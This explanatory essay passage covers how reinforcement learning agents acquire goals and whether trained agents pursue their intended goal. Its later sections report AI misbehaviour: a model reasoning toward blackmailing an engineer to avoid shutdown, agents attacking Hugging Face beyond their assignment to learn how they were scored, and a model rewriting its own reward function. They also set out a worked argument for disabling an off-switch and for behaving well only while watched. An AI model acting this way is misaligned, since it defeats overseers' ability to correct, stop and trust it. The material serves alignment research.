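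The agent has to estimate those rates. With 20 earlier and 20 later rides, the difference between the measured rates typically varies by about 16 percentage points by chance, nearly as much as the real progress with the key. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, reduce this noise by fitting a straight line to several recent success rates and using its slope. They ignore the sign of the slope, as many researchers do, so that the agent also returns to goals it is starting to forget.

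A more basic weakness is that learning progress can't single out a learnable goal before the agent has achieved it at least once. Before the courier first fetched the key, its record for the key was 0% and 0%, the same as for the roof. Agents therefore choose some of their goals at random. In Pappalardo and colleagues' baseline, learning progress determines 80% of the choices, and the other 20% are spread evenly over all goals. With the three goals above, the key would get about 87% of the practice and the other two about 7% each.

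Learning progress also doesn't measure how practice on one goal affects the others. Pappalardo and colleagues show that always choosing the goal with the most expected progress is optimal if all goals matter equally, practice on one doesn't affect success on another, and practice now doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. The last two conditions rarely hold when one network learns every goal.

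### The loop of a self-directed agent

Colas and colleagues call agents that generate their own goals autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Such an agent represents possible goals, samples one, attempts it, judges the result, updates its networks and starts again. At each step, the designer supplies some parts and the agent may learn others:

| Step | What the designer supplies | What the agent may learn |
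|---|---|---|
| Represent goals | Usually the whole goal space, such as positions in a maze | Compressed images to use as goals, and which goals are valid |
| Sample one | A criterion, such as novelty or learning progress | The estimates that the criterion needs |
| Attempt it | The available actions | The goal-conditioned policy |
| Judge the result | Usually a distance and a threshold | In a few agents, the achievement test |
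| Update | The learning algorithm | Usually nothing |

The policy is the only part that the agent always learns. In one group of methods, the test for whether the agent has achieved its goal is also learned. The agent draws a number and acts, and a second network tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits. The agent gets a higher reward when the number is easier to guess. After enough training, "skill 3" might mean going to the left end of a corridor. Nobody defined it that way, but the designer did decide that skills should be easy to tell apart.

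By the survey's definition, an agent is autotelic even if it only selects its own goals from a list. The label can also depend on what we count as part of the agent. Agent57, a program that plays video games, starts each episode by picking a setting that balances intrinsic reward against the game's own reward. Its developers don't mention goals, but Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we treat the setting as a goal and the mechanism that picks it as part of the agent. The label alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent is independent of its designer.

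### Extracting goals from rewards

Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, try to derive goals from rewards instead of having a designer list them. They define a goal as a set of equally acceptable world states that an agent wants to bring about by its own action. This definition excludes a wish for sunny weather, because no action achieves it, and "as much reward as possible", because nothing counts as having achieved it. On their account, a goal summarises a desire already present in the rewards rather than creating one.

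Their method, Latent Goal Analysis, rewrites a reward that depends on a context c and an action a:

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a)

The function h turns the context into a goal, and f turns the action into an outcome. The first term is highest when the goal and outcome match. The last two terms account for the parts of the reward that depend only on the context or only on the action. Rolf and Asada prove that this form can approximate any continuous reward function arbitrarily closely.

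Their proof also shows that the same reward can yield more than one goal. Suppose the reward is 2ca, where c and a are ordinary numbers. It can be written as −(c − a)² + c² + a², which makes "a equal to c" the goal, or as −(2c − a/2)² + 4c² + a²/4, which makes "a equal to 4c" the goal. Rolf and Asada prefer the version with the smallest leftover terms, which here is the first. However, if c is positive, the reward keeps rising as a increases, so an agent that maximises it will overshoot either goal. Extracting a goal from a reward therefore doesn't show that the reward was about reaching a goal.

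The extracted goals can still be useful. In one experiment, Rolf and Asada used data from 1.6 million visits to a news website, with 116 facts about each visitor. There were 49 articles to choose from, and a click gave a reward of 1. When the method compressed visitors and articles to five numbers each, its recommendations would have earned over 2.25 times as many clicks as random ones. A standard method needed eight numbers each to reach just over 2.15 times as many. But recommending the generally popular articles, without using any goals, already gave 2.06 times as many.

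In the second experiment, a simulated arm got a reward for having a lot to look at, and the reward was highest when its hand and an object were close together. The method learned to represent the object's position as the goal and the hand's position as the outcome, and the arm learned to reach for the object although nobody had told it to. But Rolf and Asada had supplied the coordinates of the hand and the object, mixed with two meaningless inputs, and had chosen the number of dimensions for the goal.

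### Pruning a long list

A designer who can't say which goals are useful may still be able to list a huge number of candidates. Bagaria and Schaul, in *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (2023), call these candidates proto-goals. Each is a yes-or-no test of what just happened. For NetHack, a game that describes events in text, a simple list has one proto-goal for every word that might appear on the screen.

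The agent then discards any proto-goal that fails one of three checks:

- Observed: it has happened at least once.
- Reachable: the agent can achieve it from at least one state it has been in.
- Controllable: a policy that seeks it achieves it clearly more often than a policy that avoids it.

"The sun is shining" passes the first two checks but fails the third, because the sun shines just as often when the courier tries to avoid it. The estimates behind the last two checks are rough and take little computation, since the agent uses them only to shorten the list.

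The agent scores each remaining goal by adding the average outside reward that came with it to a novelty bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has reached that goal. It then samples goals in proportion to their scores. If the courier has picked up the parcel four times and entered room 3 a hundred times, both without reward, the scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so it samples the parcel goal five times as often. To choose what to pursue next, the agent draws several novel goals and pursues the one it can reach most easily from its current position. Otherwise it might keep choosing goals far beyond its abilities.

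Once the agent succeeds at each of two goals more than 60% of the time, it adds their combination to its list of goals. For example, a courier that can get the key and reach the door gains the goal of being at the door with the key. In a taxi game on a five-by-five grid, the agent's list at first contained only places for the taxi, and later also places for the passenger. The agent never kept the passenger's destination as a goal, because the taxi can't change it.

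### A language model that rates goals

A language model knows that a key may open a door before the courier has touched either. Pappalardo and colleagues used this kind of knowledge in Craftax, a survival game with nine floors and a new world in every episode. They wrote 256 goals, such as "Place a furnace" and "Have at least 64 wood", and gave the agent a reward of 1 for achieving its current goal and 0 otherwise. The language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, didn't propose any goals. Before training, it read descriptions of the game, the goals and the learner, and answered two kinds of question about the list:

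- Would getting better at one goal help the agent with another, or make later practice on it more productive?
- Which one to three goals should the agent be competent at before it is worth practising this one directly? (The model could also answer that the agent can start straight away.)

It answered each question five times, with the goals in a different order each time. If three of the five answers indicated a link, the link got a weight of 0.6.

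During training, the agent scores each goal by multiplying the square root of its learning progress on that goal by the sum of how much the goal itself matters and how much it could help with other, unsolved goals. Every link on the way to another goal multiplies the help by 0.3. If the link from 32 wood to 64 wood has a weight of 1, and 64 wood is the only goal that matters, progress on 32 wood counts for 0.3 before some rescaling. These scores determine 80% of the agent's practice. Another 10% goes to goals that the agent still almost always fails but now seems ready for, judging by the model's second set of answers. The last 10% is random.

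The researchers first made a single goal count and used the other 255 only for practice. These are average success rates over five runs of about 1.5 billion steps:

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the two methods ended up about equal, but the model's answers made learning faster. An agent that practised only the target scored 0% on all four. Results varied widely between runs. Pappalardo and colleagues kept only targets that at least one method had learned in a trial run, so they dropped two others.

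The baseline was also at a disadvantage because it gave credit only for progress on the target, so collecting 32 wood counted for no more than looking at a cow. With the model's links, the agent in its best run practised collecting smaller amounts of wood before moving on to 64. The links mattered more than the judgements of readiness. Without the links, no method had any success with the wood or the furnace by the end of training.

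As a check, the researchers randomly swapped the goals' labels in the network of links, and some of the benefit remained. In the successful runs for the Dungeon and the furnace, the scrambled links happened to favour a useful first step, such as getting a wooden pickaxe. An agent can therefore benefit from imperfect advice, because it still checks the advice against its own progress.

### Calling on goals already learned

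When all 256 goals counted equally, the model's answers sped up early learning slightly but made little difference by the end. The gain was larger and lasted when the agent could use goals it had already learned as steps towards others.

That version of the agent has 43 ordinary actions and 256 extra ones, each of which calls a goal. A call works like this:

1. The agent may call only goals at which it succeeds at least a third of the time.
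2. It spends one step doing nothing, then acts for 32 steps as if the called goal were its own. The same network chooses the actions.
3. During those steps it may call a different goal, but this doesn't extend the time.
4. It then returns to its original goal, whether or not it achieved the called one.

Achieving the called goal earns no reward, so the agent learns to make a call only if doing so helps with its original goal. The called goal is therefore a sub-goal, and the call resembles an option with a fixed length. A complete call takes 33 steps, so the designers set the starting odds at one call for every 33 ordinary actions, which means the agent at first spends about half its time in calls.

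When the agent could call sub-goals, its average success rate was 31.3% with the model's answers and 25.5% with learning progress alone. It achieved 41.3% of the goals at least sometimes with the model's answers, and 31.6% without them. The agent learned which sub-goal to call and when, but people had written the list it chose from.

### A language model that writes sub-goals

A language model can write sub-goals for a task instead of choosing them from a fixed list. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write sub-goals for agents that carry out tasks on websites. The model receives the task, the current page and two worked examples for each type of website. If the task is to check a to-do list on GitLab, a site for software projects, and open the first item, the model writes four sub-goals: log in, go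 to the list, review it and open the first item.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such sub-goals track real progress by comparing the share of them that each run completed with whether the run succeeded. The AUROC was 0.84, which means that a randomly chosen successful run had completed a larger share than a randomly chosen failed run 84% of the time, counting ties as half. An uninformative score would get 0.5.

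The sub-goals were less reliable as a strict test of task success. Of the runs that completed all of them, 21% still failed the task, and 40% of successful runs had skipped at least one. The runs came from an agent that had trained with these sub-goals, so the figures may be lower for other agents.

Wang and colleagues then used the sub-goals in two ways. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro checks at every step which sub-goals it has completed and uses this to plan its next action. This raised its success rate on a set of 165 web tasks from 23.0% to 32.1%, or 15 more tasks. The share of runs in which it got stuck midway fell from 48.4% to 39.9%, but it stopped at a wrong answer slightly more often.

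In the second, the sub-goals help train a smaller model, Gemma 3. A separate network learns to estimate progress from 0 to 1, using successful runs in which progress rises steadily from one completed sub-goal to the next. The agent's reward at each step then includes the change in estimated progress, much as in potential-based shaping. The trained agent succeeded in 43.0% of tasks with this addition and about 35% without it. The study's headline rise from 6.4% to 43.0% includes the gain from ordinary supervised training, which had already brought the model to 30.9%.

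The method has little to offer an agent that can't reach even the first sub-goal, because its estimated progress hardly changes.

### Inventing goals or recombining them

A sceptic would say that these agents only seem to form their own sub-goals, because the language model just recombines what people have written. "Log in, then open the list" could come from any manual, and the prompt already contained human examples. In Craftax, people wrote all the goals, and the prompt included the game's recipes, so the model could work out from the prompt alone that a furnace requires stone.

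Older methods have a similar limit. Colas and colleagues note that when agents learn their goal space from experience, they can usually sample only goals similar to what they have already encountered, which restricts exploration.

Recombination can produce goals that nobody has written down. Bagaria and Schaul's agent could form 4,950 pairs from 100 mastered goals. Colas and colleagues report that the IMAGINE agent explored and generalised better when it combined parts of sentences it had seen into new goals. These agents can still only form goals from the parts they have, just as a reward machine can only express tasks in terms of its symbols.

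People also form goals by recombining existing parts, as the heavy reuse of parts in the invented bedroom games showed. If recombining parts meant that a goal was not one's own, many human goals would not be people's own either.

The sceptic's case is also weaker when agents choose goals than when they invent them, because two agents with the same list of goals and the same advice from a language model will practise different goals if their past successes differ. Rolf and Asada's arm came to use the object's position as its goal without any text, although its designers had supplied the coordinates.

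A direct test would be to put an agent in a world whose rules aren't described in any text, including the prompt, and check whether the language model proposes useful sub-goals after observing what happens. Neither the Craftax study nor the web study includes such a test.

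## Whether the agent pursues the goal it was given

Suppose in every training run the courier gets +1 for putting a parcel in the locker in room 5, which is also the last room on the right and the only one with a red door. A courier that learned "go to the locker" gets the same reward as one that learned "go to the red door" or "go right until the corridor ends", so the owner can't tell from the rewards which one she has trained. If she then moves the locker to room 2, only the courier that learned "go to the locker" will deliver parcels there, while the other two will still go to room 5.

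The reward that trains an agent can differ from the goal the trained agent acts on. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure of success that shapes an agent during learning from the target state it acts to reach. If an agent stops learning once it is deployed, only the target state still matters. People keep learning from feedback while they act, so both processes run at once in them.

### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

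The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes what an agent does without becoming what the agent wants. He was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, in which the reward only multiplies an update to the policy's parameters. If the owner disconnects the reward after training, the courier keeps delivering exactly as before, because its policy takes the room as input, not the reward.

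Now suppose room 1 has a button that gives a reward of 10. If the courier has never pressed it, training has never reinforced pressing it. A smarter courier might work out what the button does, but if training has made it care about deliveries, it will judge the button by its effect on deliveries. On Turner's account, this courier has a reason not to press the button, because the reward would make it more likely to press again, and a courier that only presses the button delivers nothing.

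Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the locker. Evolution similarly selected people for leaving descendants, yet many people use contraception. Q-learning is proven to converge on the best policy, which in this corridor means pressing the button, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. An agent in the real world can't do that, so it may never learn to press the button, just as a person can avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never taking it.

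*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The case is strongest for an agent that plans. Suppose the courier compares plans by the reward predicted by its model of the building, which includes the button. From room 3, delivering is worth 0.9, and going to room 1 to press the button is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. This courier heads for the button as soon as its model includes it, even if it has never pressed it. Ring and Orseau's agents with the delusion box were ideal planners of this kind.

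Language models fall in between. Developers often train them with policy gradients, but their pretraining text already includes a great deal about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue reward. A model may therefore reason about what the grader will accept from early in training, and if doing so raises its reward, the update strengthens that habit along with the rest of the answer. Turner has since acknowledged that he overlooked this in 2022, but he still doubts that ordinary training will produce a model whose main goal is the reward signal.

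To find out whether an agent pursues its task or the reward, researchers would have to let it choose between doing the task for no reward and getting the reward without doing the task. Reading the agent's reasoning is not enough, since "this should get a higher reward" can be a loose way of saying "this is a better answer". In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for exploiting increasingly serious flaws in its tasks and then gave it access to its own reward function. The model rewrote the function in well under 1% of trials. That counts against the idea that it pursued reward in general, although it could also have held back because it had learned to treat rewriting the function as forbidden.

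### The dispute before language models

Yudkowsky (2001) argues in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that a mind need not ultimately seek pleasure and avoid pain. He describes pain, in its most basic form, as negative feedback that makes the mental event behind a bad result less likely to happen again. An AI could apply such feedback deliberately. If it slips on a banana peel while crossing a room, it can work out that a distraction caused the fall and give less weight to whatever distracted it. This feedback serves the goal of crossing the room without requiring the AI to feel pain.

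He also disputes the stronger claim that any indicator of success becomes the system's real goal. If a counter of achieved goals had to replace the goals themselves, he argues, then the AI's belief about the counter should replace the counter, and it is unclear where this would stop. An AI that imagined a future in which its counter was enormous and its goals were neglected would judge that future by its current goals, and its reaction would be "Uh oh". Turner's argument about the button is much the same.

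Both arguments assume the agent already has a goal other than reward. They explain why it might keep that goal, but not how training would give it the right one.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) defends reinforcement learning as a framework that merely separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. Yudkowsky had criticised an earlier proposal by Hibbard, suggesting that a superintelligent AI trained to respond to smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Hibbard finds this contradictory because an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could tell a tiny picture from a human face.

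The reply shows that such an AI would know the difference, but not that it would care. The robot policies that Jiang and colleagues tested had information about the requested object inside their networks and still reached for another one. Hibbard's separation is also clearer in the training set-up than in the trained agent. The owner writes the reward function and the learning algorithm separately, but the trained courier has a single set of numbers, with no separate part for its motives.

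Richard Loosemore doubts that reward could govern a whole mind. In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, he accepts that reinforcement learning works for small tasks with clear rewards, such as keeping a model helicopter in the air, but predicts that learning to cook a meal this way would take all the computing power in the local galactic cluster. He argues that someone who goes to college and gets a good job years later did not learn to study by trying it at random and finding that it was rewarded. He also argues that psychologists who explained behaviour through reward kept having to add mechanisms for memory, analysis and planning, until these left almost nothing for reward to explain.

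Loosemore's argument has proved to be a poor forecast about capable agents, since agents trained partly with rewards now do software work that takes a skilled person a day. But most of their knowledge came from text, which is a good example of his extra machinery. His argument can still help explain where a model's goals come from. If text supplies most of what a model knows, it may also supply much of what the model aims for, and a developer who looks only at the reward function will miss that.

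### Two goals with the same reward

The best-known demonstration that a trained agent can have the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on randomly generated levels, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran straight past the coin to the end.

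Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but the intended goal does not. The reward in CoinRun was correct, unlike the reward that left out the vase, and an agent that ran past the coin scored badly under that reward.

Training for longer on the same levels would not have helped. If "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the same reward on every run, no number of runs can show which of them the agent should learn. Training needs to include runs on which the two goals predict different rewards. Langosco and colleagues found that the mistake became much rarer when the coin was away from the right-hand end in just a few per cent of the training levels.

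The designers could add those levels because they already suspected what the agent was confusing with the goal. The courier's owner can rule out "go right" by moving the locker during training. But if she moves the red door with it, the courier could still learn "go to the red door", and there is no obvious limit to the number of features that might accompany the locker.

### When useful sub-goals outrun their purpose

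In another game from Langosco and colleagues, agents were rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than chests, the agents collected more keys than they could use. They had learned to seek keys for their own sake, though keys were only a means to the reward.

Yudkowsky expected a well-designed AI to avoid this, because it can work out again whenever necessary that a sub-goal serves its main goal, and so has little to gain by making the sub-goal independent. That may be true of a system that stores its goals explicitly and derives its plans from them. The agents in the key game had only a network trained where picking up keys had always led to reward, with no explicitly stored goal from which to derive plans.

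Even a sub-goal that remains only a means to the final goal can cause problems. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that some sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and continuing to operate, help with almost any final goal. Suppose the owner will switch the courier off before it delivers with probability q, giving a return of 0, and the courier can disable the switch in one move. If the delivery is otherwise worth V, the expected return is (1 − q)V if the courier leaves the switch alone and 0.9V if it disables the switch first. Disabling the switch therefore gives the higher expected return whenever q is above 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on V or the destination, which is why the argument applies to so many goals.

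Loosemore thinks the problem is almost trivial to solve by adding a top-level goal that limits how far instrumental goals may go. A commenter on his essay objects that "power" is an abstraction nobody knows how to program. If we told a chess program to limit its power, it is unclear whether using the queen would be too powerful. The courier's owner can penalise touching the switch, but the courier could still stay out of her reach or work only while she is asleep. Loosemore complains that his opponents then assume the AI is trained by reinforcement, which leaves no programmer to write the top-level goal. That assumption now looks reasonable, because developers shape language models mostly through training and have no line of code in which to put such a goal.

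In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies worked as agents in fictional organisations and sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes reasoning that follows Omohundro's almost step by step. The model's assigned goal was to serve American interests. It reasoned that it couldn't do so once it was decommissioned, so it had to prevent this by using information about the engineer's affair.

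But the model may not have derived this from its goal. Kutasov and colleagues think it largely treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not adequately cover situations where it had to act on its own. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name should have made no difference if the model had simply calculated the best way to reach its goal.

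In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to keep them apart, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

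In most training tasks, doing the work also satisfies the scorer, just as reaching the end of the level also meant reaching the coin. When the task was impossible, these agents couldn't do the work, but they kept trying to satisfy the scorer. Knowing how the scorer works is useful for almost any graded task, so it is an instrumental sub-goal much like those Omohundro described.

It is less clear that the agents wanted reward for its own sake. Some risked failing their own task by joining experiments to get information for the others, which would be strange for an agent that cared only about its own score. Some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own attempt, though, so they may have thought they had little to lose. The finding about motives also rests on what the agents wrote, and METR had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read much of it.

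### Byrnes's objection to Silver and Sutton

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a user's feedback adjusts the reward for a goal such as "improve my fitness". Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objected in 2025 that this leaves the central problem unsolved. If an agent learns to want good feedback, it can get good feedback by misleading or pressuring the user, and the proposal gives it no concern for the user that would stop it. If the agent instead learns to want something that merely correlated with good feedback in training, nobody can predict what that will be.

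Byrnes accepts that developers can fix many visible faults by changing the reward and retraining. But a capable agent whose goal differs from the one it was given has a reason to behave well while people are watching. If it misbehaves, they will change its goal, and it will then be unlikely to achieve the old one. In Silver and Sutton's paperclip example, such an agent would foresee people's concern and make sure they never express it.

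The best reply starts from Turner's point that an agent need not pursue the signal that trained it, so the fitness agent might come to pursue fitness itself. The agent would probably be a language model that already has concepts of fitness and honesty. Training would then only have to direct it toward those concepts, which is easier than building them from heart rates. Developers would also start with weak agents whose faults are easy to spot, and learn from them before building stronger ones.

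That reply weakens Byrnes's objection as a prediction, since it gives a plausible way for things to go well. It does less to defend the proposal, because the outcome now depends on which goal the agent picks up during training, and the proposal only describes how to adjust the reward. Learning from weaker agents also helps only if what developers learn about them remains true of stronger ones.

### Training on reasons

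A developer can try to influence the goal directly by telling the model what it should value and why. Kutasov and colleagues tested this, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, using three kinds of fictional dilemma in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained copies of the model on different sets of written examples. The table shows how often each one then misbehaved, averaged over the three dilemmas:

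| Added training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example in it showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation very much like the test. These examples may have the same ambiguity as CoinRun, since they fit both "be honest and respect people's decisions" and "avoid the suspicious option in stories like this one". Explaining why the AI acts as it does favours the broader reading.

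The advice examples were the least like the test. In them, a person asks for help with a reasonable aim that they could achieve by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the AI only has to give good advice. Claude drafted the answers, then rewrote each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and act. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%, so the subject matter of the examples contributed little without well-reasoned answers.

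The models differed more on a separate automated audit that covers many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, and the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. After a model is trained directly on a test, a good result may therefore no longer show whether the model will misbehave elsewhere.

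In another set of experiments, the model was trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of this text was about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

A model can know a description of its character without adopting it, as an actor knows a part. The models that could state more of the constitution correctly also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But the models answered differently when researchers asked "what do you think?" than when they asked what Claude thinks, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

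OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the later stages of training. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, with conversations and agent tasks, the kind of document used made little difference.

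The two results don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's documents described one particular character in detail, under the model's own name, and Anthropic's tests were fictional dilemmas. Either difference could explain why reading helped in one case and not the other, and no experiment has yet tested them separately.

Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating, so their results have limited implications for cases like the Hugging Face attack, in which agents were trying to satisfy a scorer. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) judged in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His judgement deserves more weight than older models' good scores on fictional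 dilemmas, because he leads research at the same company and was writing after newer models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments still show that some kinds of training generalise much further than others.

Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. One reason to worry is that developers largely infer a model's goals from what it does and writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that read a model's internal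 activity directly. In the red door example, this would mean finding out what the courier is heading for before anyone moves the locker.
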